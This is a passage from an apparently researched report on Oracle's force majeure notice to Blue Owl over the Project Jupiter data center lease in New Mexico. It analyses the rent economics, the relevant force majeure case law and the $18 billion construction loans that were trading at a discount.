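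A six-month postponement therefore lowers Oracle's payments by about $30 million during those six months but raises its total payments over the life of the lease by $135 million. On schedule, Oracle would pay $330 million a year for 15 years, or $4.95 billion. With the postponement, it would pay $135 million for the extra six months and then the same $4.95 billion, for a total of $5.085 billion.

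Blue Owl gets more money in total, but gets much of it later. Present value puts the two cases on the same footing by counting a later payment as worth less today. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a dollar due in a year is worth about 91 cents now, and a dollar due in 15 years about 24 cents. For a payment that flows steadily at a rate of R dollars a year for T years, the formula is:

Present value = R × (1 − 1.1^−T) ÷ ln(1.1)

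The natural logarithm of 1.1, ln(1.1), is about 0.0953. All values below are as of the date when full rent was originally due to start.

| Payments to Blue Owl | On schedule | Six months late |
|---|---|---|
| Development-stage return for the extra six months | None | $132 million |
| Full return for 15 years | $2,634 million | $2,511 million |
| Total present value | $2,634 million | $2,643 million |

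Blue Owl comes out about $9 million ahead, or 0.3 percent of its equity. It loses about $29 million at the start, when it gets the lower return instead of the higher one, and gains about $39 million from six more months of full rent at the end. With the 18-year term that Cleanview reported, the extra rent would come later and be worth less, so the gain and loss would almost exactly cancel.

The comparison makes the postponement look slightly better than it is. If the lease ended on time, Blue Owl would get the buildings back six months sooner and could sell them or rent them to someone else. If it netted $3 billion from a sale after repaying any remaining debt, waiting six more months for that money would cost it about $33 million in present value, and the postponement as a whole would cost it about $24 million, or 0.8 percent of its equity. If it could instead rent the buildings out again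 at once on the same terms, the extra rent from Oracle would be worth nothing to it, and it would still lose the whole $29 million, or just under 1 percent of its equity.

On any of these assumptions, a six-month postponement barely affects the value of Blue Owl's investment. A longer one, or one in which Oracle stopped paying the equity return, would be more serious:

| Change in Blue Owl's present value | Six months | Three years |
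|---|---|---|
| Lease payments only | +$9 million (0.3% of equity) | +$50 million (1.7%) |
| Lease payments and a $3 billion sale at the end | −$24 million (0.8%) | −$129 million (4.3%) |
| The same, with no equity return during the postponement | −$156 million (5.2%) | −$834 million (27.8%) |

So the amount Oracle pays during the postponement matters more to Blue Owl than how long the postponement lasts. Three years at the development-stage rent would cost Blue Owl less than six months with no equity return.

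### What the example leaves out

Thirty million dollars is very little for a project of this size, so it is unclear why Oracle would risk alarming its investors over it. Oracle may have wanted to protect its rights in case the delay grew. The full rent may also include much more than a higher return for Blue Owl.

The most likely addition is loan repayment. Borrowers on construction projects often pay only interest, or add the interest to the loan, until the building is finished. They start repaying the principal once the building earns rent. If Oracle's full rent had to repay $18 billion in equal amounts over 15 years, repayment would add $1.2 billion a year, 20 times the $60 million difference in the example. Postponing the full rent by six months would delay $600 million of that.

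Oracle would still owe that money, plus interest for the extra time, so the benefit would be in cash flow. It is a guess that the full rent works this way. Oracle pays the debt costs, according to the reports, but they don't specify whether these include principal, and the banks may expect a refinancing instead. The $30 million is a fair estimate of the relief on the equity return, but the actual change in Oracle's payments could be many times larger.

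### Who pays for a delay

Oracle would bear most of the cost of late power even if Blue Owl accepted the notice.

| Cost of delay | Who bears it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on the loans | Oracle | Reuters' source |
| Development-stage return on equity | Oracle | Reuters' source |
| The extra return due after completion | Blue Owl, during the postponement | Reuters' source |
| The power plant | Oracle | Oracle's public promise |
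| Idle computing equipment | Oracle, presumably | County bond papers |
| Higher construction costs for the buildings | Unknown | No report covers this |

Interest is probably the largest item in the lease itself. Once the project company borrows the full $18 billion, each percentage point of interest costs $180 million a year, three times what Oracle would save on the equity return. Oracle would still have to pay this interest despite the notice, and a longer wait would increase it.

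Oracle has promised to fund the power plant in full, so it could not easily pass the extra costs of a late plant to Blue Owl or local electricity customers. It might recover some of them from its suppliers, depending on contracts that are also private.

Idle equipment could cost more than any of this, because chips lose value whether or not they are running. As a rough illustration, $10 billion of chips with a five-year useful life lose about $1 billion of value in six months, more than 30 times the $30 million of relief. Oracle can avoid much of this loss by ordering the chips later or sending them to another site, which it can't do with a building. A warning two years before the opening date gives it time to do so.

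In the example, Blue Owl's share is $5 million a month for as long as the postponement lasts. The power plant's developer expected to lose $325 million a month from a late permit, 65 times as much. That figure may include costs unrelated to the lease, but if it is even roughly right, the notice covers only a small part of the cost of delay.

Without the notice, Oracle would bear nearly all the cost of failing to secure power, including the full rent on buildings it could not use. The notice would modestly favor Oracle by making Blue Owl wait longer for its higher return. Blue Owl could reasonably object, since it was never responsible for securing the power.

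### If Blue Owl rejects the notice

Sending a notice does not give Oracle a postponement. According to Free Press Journal's summary of Bloomberg's sources, the three-year delay depends on both sides agreeing that a force majeure event happened. Oracle has played down the notice's effect. In *Oracle invokes ‘force majeure’ to shield itself from data center issues*, Sunil (2026) quotes its statement that such notices are "commonplace" in large developments and that companies often use them to preserve their contractual rights. Oracle added that they do not by themselves establish a delay.

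If Blue Owl refused and Oracle accepted the refusal, the original schedule would stand. In the example, Oracle would owe the $330 million a year from the original date, plus the debt costs, even if the fuel cells were not running. The lease reportedly gives Oracle no right to terminate, so it could not avoid these payments by ending the lease.

Oracle could also contest the refusal. It might pay the full rent under protest and try to recover the difference, or withhold the difference and risk a claim that it had broken the lease. A court or an arbitrator would then decide whether late power counts as force majeure under the contract, which is harder to settle when the tenant was responsible for getting the power. Withholding rent would be riskier, since the banks that lent to the project company are relying on it.

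A decision may not be needed soon, because the higher rent is not due until the operating term begins. The dispute could disappear if the permit arrives early enough in 2027. Blue Owl could also accept a short postponement and reserve the right to dispute a longer one. In the example, a six-month postponement on the terms that Reuters' source described would cost Blue Owl less than 1 percent of its equity, and a legal fight with the tenant that pays all the rent could easily do more harm. A three-year postponement would be harder to accept, especially if Oracle wanted to stop paying the equity return.

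### What the companies say about the commitments

Blue Owl has said that the notice does not change the financial commitments to the project, and its spokesman described the two companies as "fully aligned". Blue Owl did not say in either statement that it had accepted Oracle's claim. Oracle could still be committed to paying 15 years of full rent if the start date moved, so Blue Owl's wording would be accurate whether it accepted or rejected the postponement. Blue Owl also has a reason to emphasize what has not changed, because its investors and lenders depend on Oracle's rent.

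Bloomberg reported that it was uncertain whether the notice would free Oracle from its financial obligations, according to a Reuters summary published by KSL. The terms that Reuters' source described later that day largely rule out cancelling those obligations, since Oracle would remain the tenant and owe the full rent for the whole planned term. It is still uncertain whether Oracle can postpone the payments, because it needs either Blue Owl's agreement or a ruling in its favor. Neither company has announced an agreement.

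## Whether power delays count as force majeure in law

A late power supply excuses a tenant only if the contract allows it. American courts treat a force majeure clause as a bargain between the two sides, so the same delay may be excused under one lease but not another. On the public facts, Oracle would probably struggle under the general rules because it reportedly agreed to secure the power itself. It may do better under a special power provision reportedly in the lease.

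*Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout*, a guide to New York and Delaware law by the litigation firm Quinn Emanuel, explains how courts decide these disputes. A court asks whether the clause covers the event and whether the event caused the failure to perform. It also considers whether the party claiming force majeure could have controlled or foreseen the event, gave proper notice, and tried to work around the problem. Then it decides how much relief the clause gives. The party claiming force majeure has to prove that it meets each of the clause's requirements.

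### Which state's law applies

Neither company has disclosed which state's law governs the lease. This matters because, according to Quinn Emanuel, New York courts read force majeure clauses narrowly, while Delaware courts have been more willing to enforce broad wording between experienced companies. Broad wording can also hurt a tenant. In *Simon Property Group v. Regal Entertainment Group* (Delaware, 2022), a cinema chain still owed rent after the government shut its mall during the pandemic, because the clause put the risk of unforeseeable events on tenants.

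New Mexico law could also apply. A 2025 lease between the data center developer Applied Digital and the cloud company CoreWeave, included in Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025), is governed by the law of the state where the property is. The rules vary by state, and Seyfarth's *50 State Survey of Legal Excusability* covers each one. The main cases below come from New York, whose law companies often choose for large contracts. A New Mexico court could reach a different result.

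### The wording of the clause

The leading New York decision is *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets, Inc.* (1987), from the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. Kel Kim ran a roller skating rink in a former supermarket, under a lease that required $1 million in total liability coverage. Its insurer declined to renew the policy during a shortage of such insurance, and Kel Kim could find only half the required amount. The landlord gave it 30 days to fix the problem or leave.

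The lease excused delays from causes including labor disputes, failure of utility service, restrictive government rules and "other similar causes". The court held that a clause ordinarily excuses a party only if it specifically includes the event, and that general words at the end of a list cover only events of the same kind. Insurance was not on the list, and it was different in kind because it protected the landlord's finances, while the listed events affected the daily running of a business. Kel Kim lost the lease, although it had found the full insurance by then.

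Under the same clause, Oracle would have a better argument than Kel Kim did. The clause listed both utilities and government rules, and a data center cannot run without electricity. But Oracle is waiting for a private plant that nobody has started to build, and Blue Owl could answer that "failure of utility service" normally means the loss of an existing supply.

Blue Owl could also use the court's point that Kel Kim should have foreseen the insurance problem when it "specifically undertook that obligation in the lease". The court was discussing impossibility, a separate defense, but it gave much the same reason for reading force majeure clauses narrowly. Oracle reportedly undertook to secure the power, which is probably the biggest weakness in its case. That does not necessarily defeat its case, because force majeure clauses exist to excuse duties that a party has undertaken. If Oracle's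 lease lists late power or permit delays as force majeure events, the clause can excuse Oracle even though it undertook to secure the power.

The lease may do something like this. Free Press Journal describes a three-year delay in rent tied to the power commitments, which would be the kind of specific bargain about late power that New York courts look for.

### Government delay, control and foreseeability

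*Macalloy Corp. v Metallurg, Inc* (2000) is a useful case on government restrictions. It comes from the Supreme Court, New York County, which is a trial court despite its name. Macalloy ran a ferrochrome plant that produced hazardous waste. In April 1998, federal officials ordered it to treat the waste by a more expensive method. Macalloy hoped to change their minds and signed a contract in May to buy chrome ore. The officials confirmed their order that summer. Macalloy decided complying would cost too much, shut the plant and argued that it no longer had to buy the ore.

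Macalloy's contract covered both plant shutdowns and government restrictions imposed after the contract date, but the court rejected both arguments because Macalloy had chosen to close the plant and the restriction predated the contract. Macalloy's mistaken belief that officials would give way did not make the restriction a new one. In a 2001 decision available on the case-law site Leagle, an appeals court agreed that the shutdown was no excuse, because force majeure clauses apply only to circumstances beyond the parties' control.

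Blue Owl could describe Oracle's position in similar terms, since the power plant always needed an air permit and Oracle signed a lease hoping the state would grant one in time. Oracle could reply that it is relying on later decisions by officials. The State Land Office refused the pipeline's route in March and July 2026, and the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the permit hearing in August. Oracle controlled none of these decisions. The court's halt is its best example because no amount of money would have let the hearing go ahead, whereas Macalloy could have complied with the order it faced by spending more.

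The change of design is harder for Oracle to explain. In its June press release, Oracle called the switch to fuel cells "Oracle's and Yucca Growth Infrastructure's decision", and the switch restarted the permit process. Oracle could plausibly argue that it changed the design to avoid delay, since the new design cut local pollution so much that it was more likely to win approval. But the switch certainly lost months, and its benefit remains uncertain because the state has not approved either design.

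The press release also makes it difficult for Oracle to blame Yucca, the power plant's developer. A June 2026 tax agreement for a data center in Haskell County, Texas, defines force majeure to include events "not reasonably within the control" of the party seeking to be excused. Under a similar definition, Oracle would have to explain why a decision it had publicly shared with Yucca was outside its control.

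Whether a power delay was foreseeable depends partly on when Oracle signed the lease, and that date is not public. In 2025, county commissioners split over the project and opponents went to court. Quinn Emanuel lists community opposition, permitting delays and power constraints among the risks that companies signing AI infrastructure contracts today may struggle to call unforeseen. In March 2026, Oracle wrote that the permits would let the project build its power plants "if approved". Oracle may have signed the lease before then, so this is only modest evidence of what it expected at signing.

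Oracle could accept that a slow permit was foreseeable and still argue that nobody would have predicted a unanimous order from the state's highest court to stop the hearing. It could also argue that foreseeability is irrelevant. Some courts require an event to be unforeseeable even when the contract does not state that requirement, but this makes little sense for an event the contract lists, because the parties must have foreseen it.

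### Causation

The event must also have caused the failure. In *NextEra Energy Marketing v. Macquarie Energy* (2025), a federal court in New York considered a seller that failed to deliver natural gas during Winter Storm Uri, the 2021 storm that cut power and gas supplies in Texas. The seller blamed government orders, but the court found that they were not the cause because the seller had moved the buyer down its delivery list hours before officials issued them. Quinn Emanuel applies the same reasoning to construction, where a contractor that was already 60 days behind when a tariff took effect will have trouble blaming the tariff for the whole delay.

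Oracle would therefore need to show how much of any delay came from events the clause covers. The New Mexico Supreme Court's halt lasted 25 days. If a court excused only those days, the postponement would be worth about $4 million to Oracle, based on the $5 million a month in the earlier example of Blue Owl's return.

Oracle could ask for more, because the hearing did not go ahead once the halt ended. But the hearing officer's departure and the developers' request for a later date make it harder to blame the court for the delay after the halt.

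The progress on the buildings helps Oracle, because it makes the power supply the obvious cause if the campus opens late.

### Why higher cost alone usually fails

Courts rarely excuse a party from a contract because it has become more expensive to perform. The classic New York authority is the Court of Appeals' decision in *407 East 61st Garage Inc v Savoy Fifth Ave Corp* (1968). A hotel operator that had a five-year agreement with a garage to serve its guests closed the hotel after heavy losses. The court held that financial hardship does not excuse performance, even if it leads to bankruptcy. It sent the case back to decide whether the operator had promised to keep the hotel open for the full five years.

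This rule exists because prices are among the main risks a contract allocates. If a party could leave whenever costs rose, a fixed price would offer no protection. There are exceptions in extreme cases. Quinn Emanuel cites a 2023 Texas federal case, *LNG Americas v. Chevron*, in which a winter storm counted as force majeure because the cost of replacement gas had become totally disproportionate to the contract price.

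The rule matters because Reuters' first summary of the Bloomberg report, published by KSL, said Oracle was seeking protection from "potential cost increases". If the notice rests on higher costs, it will probably fail. A permit requirement that makes it illegal to build the plant until the state acts is a much better basis.

The pipeline is somewhere between the two. Trucked gas could supply the first buildings, so a court might find only a higher cost for those. But Oracle could reasonably argue that trucking gas for the whole campus is impractical.

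### Notice and the duty to mitigate

Contracts often require notice within 10 to 30 days of the event, and a company can lose a valid claim by missing the deadline. In 2012, a federal bankruptcy court in Delaware accepted that force majeure had occurred but refused an extension because the company had not followed the notice procedure (*In re Magna Entertainment*).

This gives Oracle a sensible reason to have sent a notice two years before the campus was due to open. If its lease allowed 30 days from the start of the court's halt on August 23, Oracle had until September 22 to give notice. A 10-day limit would have expired on September 2. Oracle would have missed either deadline for the first pipeline refusal, in March, unless it sent an earlier notice that has not become public.

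Oracle may have given notice too early, since it has not missed the 2028 opening date and cannot yet prove how late the power will be. Some force majeure clauses apply only when an event "prevents" performance, while others cover events that hinder or delay it. Under the stricter wording, Oracle might have to wait until it can show that the power will not arrive in time.

A party claiming force majeure usually also has to look for ways around the problem. In *J.P. Morgan Ventures Energy v. Miami Wind I* (New York, 2022), wind farms that could not generate enough electricity during Winter Storm Uri still had to buy it elsewhere, because their contract did not limit them to their own turbines. Quinn Emanuel advises companies to keep records of any alternatives they considered, including temporary power and switching on a site in stages.

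Oracle has some evidence of effort, including its July letter supporting the permit and Yucca's request for an earlier hearing. It can also argue that the draft permit leaves it few stopgaps. Blue Owl could ask why Oracle chose a plan with so little backup, whether it sought a larger grid connection, and whether it could open the first building on time with only part of the plant.

### How leases usually treat late power and rent

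Even if late power counts as force majeure, Oracle may still owe the rent. A missing permit can stop a company from supplying electricity but not from making a payment, and many clauses reflect this difference. Under a sample lease on Law Insider, a contract database, force majeure does not excuse the tenant from paying rent. Construction contracts more often give a late builder extra time, and some also excuse the fixed damages it would owe for each day of delay.

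In an ordinary data center lease, the landlord usually bears much of the risk of late power. The law firm Torys (2026) explains that rent often depends on how many kilowatts the landlord guarantees to deliver. The CoreWeave lease, for example, bases rent on 25,000 kilowatts for each of six data halls. The landlord must get the permits for its own work, and payments for a hall start only when the landlord has met certain conditions. Applied Digital removed those conditions and the definition of force majeure from the public copy, so even a published lease can omit the terms that matter most in a dispute.

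Tenants sometimes take responsibility for securing power. Bishop and Kuschel (2026), in *Data Center Lease Considerations*, advise that a lease may need to specify which side will arrange utilities, and add that tenants typically seek compensation and termination rights for service interruptions. Oracle reportedly has the duty to secure the power and no right to terminate the lease.

Lenders are one reason for such terms. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) calls power the main data center risk and warns that open-ended rent reductions make a lease hard to finance. The law firm prefers an absolute triple-net lease, in which the tenant pays taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of a fixed rent. It recommends allowing termination only for a serious landlord default or prolonged force majeure, if at all. For cuts in grid power, it suggests either a limited rent reduction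 or having the tenant pay full rent and receive a credit later, funded by what remains after loan payments but before the owner takes its profit.

Clifford Chance cites Oracle's Michigan campus as an example of a strong lease, with a fixed timetable and a large tenant backing the rent. Project Jupiter has a separate lease, but its reported terms would protect lenders similarly, because Oracle would keep paying the debt costs during a postponement. Such a narrow postponement is more believable than a general right to stop paying rent, because the banks could have accepted it.

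Oracle might try to recover its losses from the companies supplying the power. Seyfarth's *Contracting for Delivery Certainty in Data Center Power* (2026) advises developers that buy on-site power from private companies to demand certainty about the schedule. Whether Oracle got such promises from Yucca or Bloom is unknown. An extension from Blue Owl would not automatically give Oracle more time under its contract with OpenAI.

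### Defenses outside the contract

If the lease's force majeure clause did not help, Oracle could try defenses that courts recognize even when a contract lacks one. These defenses are narrower, and such a clause may rule them out because the parties have already agreed on what excuses them from performing.

- **Impossibility** applies in New York when an unforeseeable event destroys the subject of the contract or the means of performing it. Oracle can still pay rent, and the buildings still exist.
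- **Impracticability** is a looser version that some states use. Performance must have become extremely difficult or expensive because of an event that both sides had assumed would not happen. Oracle would have trouble showing that both sides assumed a quick permit when they gave one of them the job of securing power.
- **Frustration of purpose** applies when a party can still perform but the contract has become nearly worthless to it. This fits a data center without electricity better, but a delay of months in a lease of 15 years or more would not normally be enough. The *Macalloy* court also refused this defense because the problem was foreseeable.

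Norton Rose Fulbright's *Defenses of impossibility of performance and frustration of purpose* notes that impossibility arguments rarely get past the early stages of a New York case. In *Zero Carbon Holdings v. Aspiration Partners* (2024), a federal court in New York rejected impossibility and frustration defenses from a carbon credit developer that blamed regulatory delays, bad weather and political turmoil in Brazil. These defenses also usually end a party's duties altogether, but Oracle reportedly wants to keep the lease and pay the higher rent later.

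### The unpublished terms that would decide the case

The lease could make Oracle's claim easy or hopeless, depending on a few provisions.

| Term in the lease | Would help Oracle | Would help Blue Owl |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Permit delays, court orders or late power | A list without them, or an exclusion for power |
| Rent | Full rent starts later if power is late | Rent is due whatever happens |
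| Effect required | The event delays performance | The event prevents performance |
| Control | Delays by Oracle's suppliers count | Yucca's decisions count as Oracle's |
| Notice | The deadline starts when Oracle expects a delay | The deadline starts with each official decision |
| Disagreement | A court or arbitrator can decide | No postponement without Blue Owl's consent |

The rent term is probably the most important. If it requires full rent in all circumstances, Oracle could win every argument about permits and still have to pay. If it postpones rent when power is late, most of the general case law would matter much less, and the dispute would be about the cause and length of the delay.

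The lease's term on disagreement also matters. If both sides must agree to a postponement, Oracle's notice is little more than a request. It seems more likely that the lease lets someone settle a dispute, since Oracle would have gained little from a right to postpone that Blue Owl could always block.

### Sending a notice and winning the claim

A notice only starts a claim. Quinn Emanuel warns that if the claim fails, a court may treat the notice as a repudiation, meaning a refusal to perform the contract. Under New York law, the other party to a long-term commercial contract may also be able to demand assurance that the sender will perform, and treat a failure to give it as a repudiation.

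Oracle's public assurances about the project make it hard to accuse Oracle of abandoning its lease. But Blue Owl could later quote them to argue that nothing had delayed the project in September 2026.

Either company could ask a court, before any full rent is due, to declare what the lease requires. Kel Kim and Macalloy both brought such cases. A judge might decide it is too early to rule while the campus could still open on time, and both companies have good reason to wait for the permit decision.

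By early December 2026, no lawsuit over the notice had become public, and Blue Owl had not publicly accepted or rejected Oracle's claim. There could still be a dispute, because companies often agree to settle disputes in private arbitration. Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026) advises companies to negotiate the arbitration clauses in data center contracts together with the force majeure terms, since an arbitrator with the wrong powers could upset how the contract divides risk.

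## The $18 billion of loans behind the campus

About 20 banks agreed in late 2025 to lend roughly $18 billion for the construction of Project Jupiter. They planned to sell much of that debt to other lenders. By September 18, 2026, six days before Oracle's notice became public, they were already quoting it at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar.

### How a project company borrows to build

A project company begins with little more than a site, a construction plan and a tenant. Its owner puts in some money as equity, and the tenant signs a lease before the buildings exist. Banks then commit to lend a fixed sum, which the company draws in stages as the builders bill it.

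Lenders to a project company can usually claim only that company's assets, which are the land, the buildings and the lease. Blue Owl could lose its $3 billion if the campus failed, but on the usual terms it would not owe the banks their $18 billion. The banks therefore depend on the rent, since a half-empty data center in the desert with no power would probably sell for much less than it cost to build.

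Banks test the rent by dividing it by the company's yearly loan payments. Suppose, for illustration, that the company repaid $18 billion in level payments over 15 years at 6 percent interest:

Yearly payment = $18 billion × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06^−15) = $1.85 billion

If the rent also gave Blue Owl the $330 million a year from the earlier example, it would total $2.18 billion, or 1.18 times the loan payment. The rent could fall by about 15 percent and still cover that payment. The lenders therefore need a tenant that pays nearly everything it owes for many years, and it matters more to them that Oracle is the tenant than that Blue Owl is the equity investor. Peck (2026), in *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks*, noted the day after the news of the notice that Oracle's commitment had helped the developers get the loans.

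### The terms of the loan

Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025) first reported the deal on November 7, citing unnamed people. It named Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group (MUFG) as administrative agents, which handle payments and paperwork for the other lenders. *Banks lend $18 billion for Oracle-tied data center project, Bloomberg News reports* (Biswas, 2025), a Reuters summary of the story, gives the terms.

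| Term | As reported in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amount | About $18 billion |
| Interest | 2.5 percentage points above SOFR (under discussion) |
| Maturity | Four years |
| Extensions | Two, of one year each |
| Sale to further lenders | Commitments expected by late November 2025 |

The loan's interest rate is 2.5 percentage points above the secured overnight financing rate (SOFR), a benchmark for overnight borrowing, so it rises and falls with SOFR. Once the company has drawn the full $18 billion, the 2.5-point margin alone will cost $450 million a year. If SOFR is 3.5 percent, total interest will be $1.08 billion a year, which Oracle reportedly has to cover.

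The banks may have lent the same amount against each of the four data center buildings, though this is a guess. S&P Global (2026) found a deed of trust, a document that gives a lender a claim on property, filed in November 2025 for a $4.5 billion credit line on seven parcels of land in Doña Ana County. That is exactly a quarter of the $18 billion, and the county's bond papers assign each building to a separate company.

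If the campus is late, the loan's maturity matters more than its interest rate. The four-year bank loan dates from late 2025 and matures in late 2029, only about a year after the campus is due to be complete. The company could not repay $18 billion from one year's rent, so it presumably plans to refinance with long-term debt once the campus is running. New lenders would want to see tenants paying full rent, or a firm date when they will start.

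A six-month delay leaves time for that, but the three-year postponement that Bloomberg's sources described would leave little. If full rent was due in mid-2028, the postponement would move it to mid-2031, well after the loan's original maturity and only months before the last possible one, in late 2031. Extensions also tend to come with conditions, such as a fee or proof of progress on construction. The borrower could therefore have trouble repaying the loan even if the lenders had received every interest payment on time.

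### How banks sell the debt on

Banks that arrange a loan this large rarely intend to keep all of it. The lead banks first underwrite the loan, promising the whole amount so that the borrower can start building. They then bring in other banks to share the commitment, and later offer smaller pieces to a wider group of banks and investors. At Project Jupiter, the four lead banks had brought in others by November 7 and were about to begin the wider sale, known as retail syndication.

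The lead banks earn fees for taking the risk that nobody will buy the loans. If investors will pay only 95 cents on the dollar for a loan that the banks funded at or near full value, the banks can accept the loss or keep the loan. Keeping it ties up capital that regulators require them to hold against it, and counts toward their own limits on lending to one company or industry. If twenty banks shared the $18 billion equally, each would have $900 million in loans, a large amount to depend on a single tenant.

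The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that the wider sale had stalled, leaving banks with more Oracle-related debt than they had intended to keep, according to 高's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*. Commitments were due by late November 2025, so the banks had been trying to sell the loans for about ten months.

### The Texas and Wisconsin loans

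Banks had the same trouble with a bigger set of loans for two other sites that Oracle leases, Project Frontier in Texas and Project Lighthouse in Wisconsin. Bloomberg's *CREDIT DAYBOOK AMERICAS* (2025) reported on October 24 that banks led by JPMorgan and MUFG were about to launch this $38 billion debt offering, the largest yet for AI infrastructure. It had two parts, of $23.25 billion and $14.75 billion.

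A month later the Financial Times reported talks on "another" $38 billion for Oracle and the data center builder Vantage, as summarized in Trade The News' *GROUP OF BANKS SAID TO BE TALKS TO LEND ANOTHER $38BN* (2025). This is almost certainly the same debt, because the newspaper later put the total for the New Mexico, Texas and Wisconsin sites at just over $56 billion, which is too little to include a second $38 billion.

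By May 2026, JPMorgan, MUFG and other lenders had spent more than six months trying to distribute the Texas and Wisconsin loans, and some banks had offered investors outside banking pieces of the loans at a discount. Tech Newsday's *Banks look to offload AI data centre debt*, which summarizes another Financial Times report, quotes Matthew Moniot of the investment firm Man Group on deals of this size: "Banks very quickly start choking." Some news sites recirculated the May report in October as if it were new, which made it look like a reaction to Oracle's notice.

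PERE Credit's *Real estate private credit gets its chance* reports that banks behind Oracle-backed projects were also offering stakes to private firms that normally lend against commercial property. These firms have no deposits to protect and can accept more risk, but they usually want a higher return than 2.5 points over SOFR. Selling at a discount is the simplest way to raise their return without renegotiating the loan.

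### What 90 cents on the dollar means

At 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, $18 billion of debt is worth about $16.0 billion to $16.4 billion. The difference of $1.6 billion to $2 billion is a paper loss that only the banks that sell have to take. The project company that borrowed the money still owes the full $18 billion to whoever holds the loans.

These prices were quotes, and a bank that tried to sell a large amount at once would probably have received less. Some of the money may also have been undrawn in September. A loan buyer normally gets the discount on the undrawn part too, because it takes over the duty to lend that money later at full value. At a price of 90, the seller of a completely undrawn $10 million piece would pay the buyer $1 million to take it.

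The discount raises the buyer's return in two ways. If the loan is fully drawn and pays 6 percent interest once a year, a buyer who paid 90 cents on the dollar earns 6.7 percent a year in interest. The buyer also collects a full dollar at maturity, and if maturity is three years away, the 10-cent gain adds about 3.4 percent a year. The total return is about 10 percent a year, or 4 points more than a bank that lent at par earns.

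The yield y at a price of P cents, with T years left, solves this equation:

P = 6 ÷ (1 + y) + 6 ÷ (1 + y)² + … + 106 ÷ (1 + y)^T

| Time until repayment | Extra yearly yield at 90 cents | Extra yearly yield at 85 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Two years (refinanced when the campus is complete) | 5.9 points | 9.3 points |
| Three years (roughly the original maturity) | 4.0 points | 6.3 points |
| Five years (roughly both extensions) | 2.5 points | 4.0 points |

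A different assumption about SOFR would barely change these numbers, but the time until repayment affects them a lot, so a delay can hurt a buyer even when the tenant keeps paying. Someone who bought at 90 expecting repayment in two years, but was repaid in five, would earn less than half the extra yield they expected.

A bank that sells at 90 cents on the dollar immediately loses 10 cents, as much as it would earn from the 2.5-point margin over the loan's original four years. Banks do not normally accept such a loss just to tidy their balance sheets, so at least some of them must have been under pressure to reduce their exposure or have expected worse prices later.

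The price also implies a rough estimate of default risk. If lenders expected to recover 60 cents on the dollar after a default, a 10-cent discount would match a default risk of about one in four. The market's own estimate was surely lower, because part of the discount compensates buyers for holding a loan that is hard to resell. The equity also gives buyers some protection. At 90 cents on the dollar, the loans would cost $16.2 billion in total and carry first claim on buildings that will have cost about $21 billion, although the buildings would probably sell for less than that without electricity.

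### The debt after the notice

The market's first reaction to the notice was fairly mild. The cost of credit default swaps, which insure against a default by Oracle, rose on September 24, Peck reported. Investors also demanded higher yields on data center bonds that depend on Oracle as a tenant, but part of that increase had reversed by the end of the day.

The 10-cent discount on the campus loans, which were trading at 90 cents on the dollar, is a stronger sign of trouble than the 77-cent price of Oracle's own bonds due in 2055. Those bonds pay a fixed rate and have almost 30 years left, so they lose a lot of value when market interest rates rise, even if nobody doubts the borrower. The campus loans mature in a few years and their interest moves with the market, so rising rates affect their price much less.

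A postponement also affects the two groups of creditors differently. Johnathan Owen, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, told Axios that a company would not want to make lease payments on a project that does not yet exist. Oracle's bondholders benefit if Oracle can hold on to that money. The landlord's lenders are waiting for those payments, although Oracle's reported duty to cover the debt costs protects them from most of the effect.

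The next test came on November 5, when a seller put about a dozen data center loans worth roughly $500 million up for auction. Bloomberg identified the seller as the Dutch bank ING, which had not confirmed it, according to Ehsan (2026), in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*. The seller used a process called bids wanted in competition, in which the holder circulates a list of loans and buyers submit sealed bids by a deadline. Banks more often sell loans privately and one at a time. Bids of at least $10 million were due on November 19, and the sale was among the first auctions to consist only of data center debt, according to *中期选举后“黑天鹅”真要飞？* (2026) by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社.

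Project Jupiter accounted for $25 million of the pool, a twentieth of what ING was selling and about 0.14 percent of the campus's loans. The other loans were to data center operators including CyrusOne, EdgeConnex and Vantage. Ehsan pointed out that nobody had called any of the loans impaired, and that a bank might sell simply to reduce its exposure to one industry or to free up capital.

The auction started on November 5, when the Nasdaq-100 index fell by more than 6 percent and Oracle's shares by almost 7 percent. Democrats had won heavily in that week's midterm elections, and the incoming governor of Texas wanted data center construction in the state to stop.

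Société Générale, a French bank, also wanted to sell about $300 million of the Texas and Wisconsin debt, according to 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026), the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao's account of a Financial Times report. The report appeared on November 18, the day before ING's deadline. Its sources expected the Project Jupiter loans to sell for about 85 cents on the dollar, while quotes for the Texas and Wisconsin loans were still above 90.

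| | Project Jupiter | Texas and Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | About $18 billion | About $38 billion |
| Lead banks named in reports | Sumitomo Mitsui, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs, MUFG | JPMorgan, MUFG |
| First reported discount | September 2026, 89 to 91 cents | By May 2026, size unknown |
| November 2026 | About 85 cents expected | Above 90 cents quoted |

At 85 cents on the dollar, ING would lose $3.75 million on its $25 million piece. That is trivial for a large bank, but it equals the loan's margin over six years, its longest possible term. By early December, neither the auction's result nor any later price for the Project Jupiter loans had become public. The 85 cents is what people close to the sale expected just before the bids came in, so it is weaker evidence than a completed trade.

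### What explains the discount

Three causes are plausible, and they overlap. Power for the campus is late, Oracle's credit has weakened, and banks have lent so much for AI data centers that they are running out of capacity to lend more.

The November prices help separate the causes of the discount. Oracle is the tenant at all three sites, so doubts about Oracle should lower the price of all three sets of loans, and so should banks' limited capacity to hold more loans. The Texas and Wisconsin loans were down less than 10 cents on the dollar, while Project Jupiter's were down about 15 cents. If the loans are otherwise alike, problems particular to New Mexico account for more than 5 cents, or at least a third of the discount. The loans may differ in maturity, interest margin or how the leases protect the lenders, so this split is only approximate.

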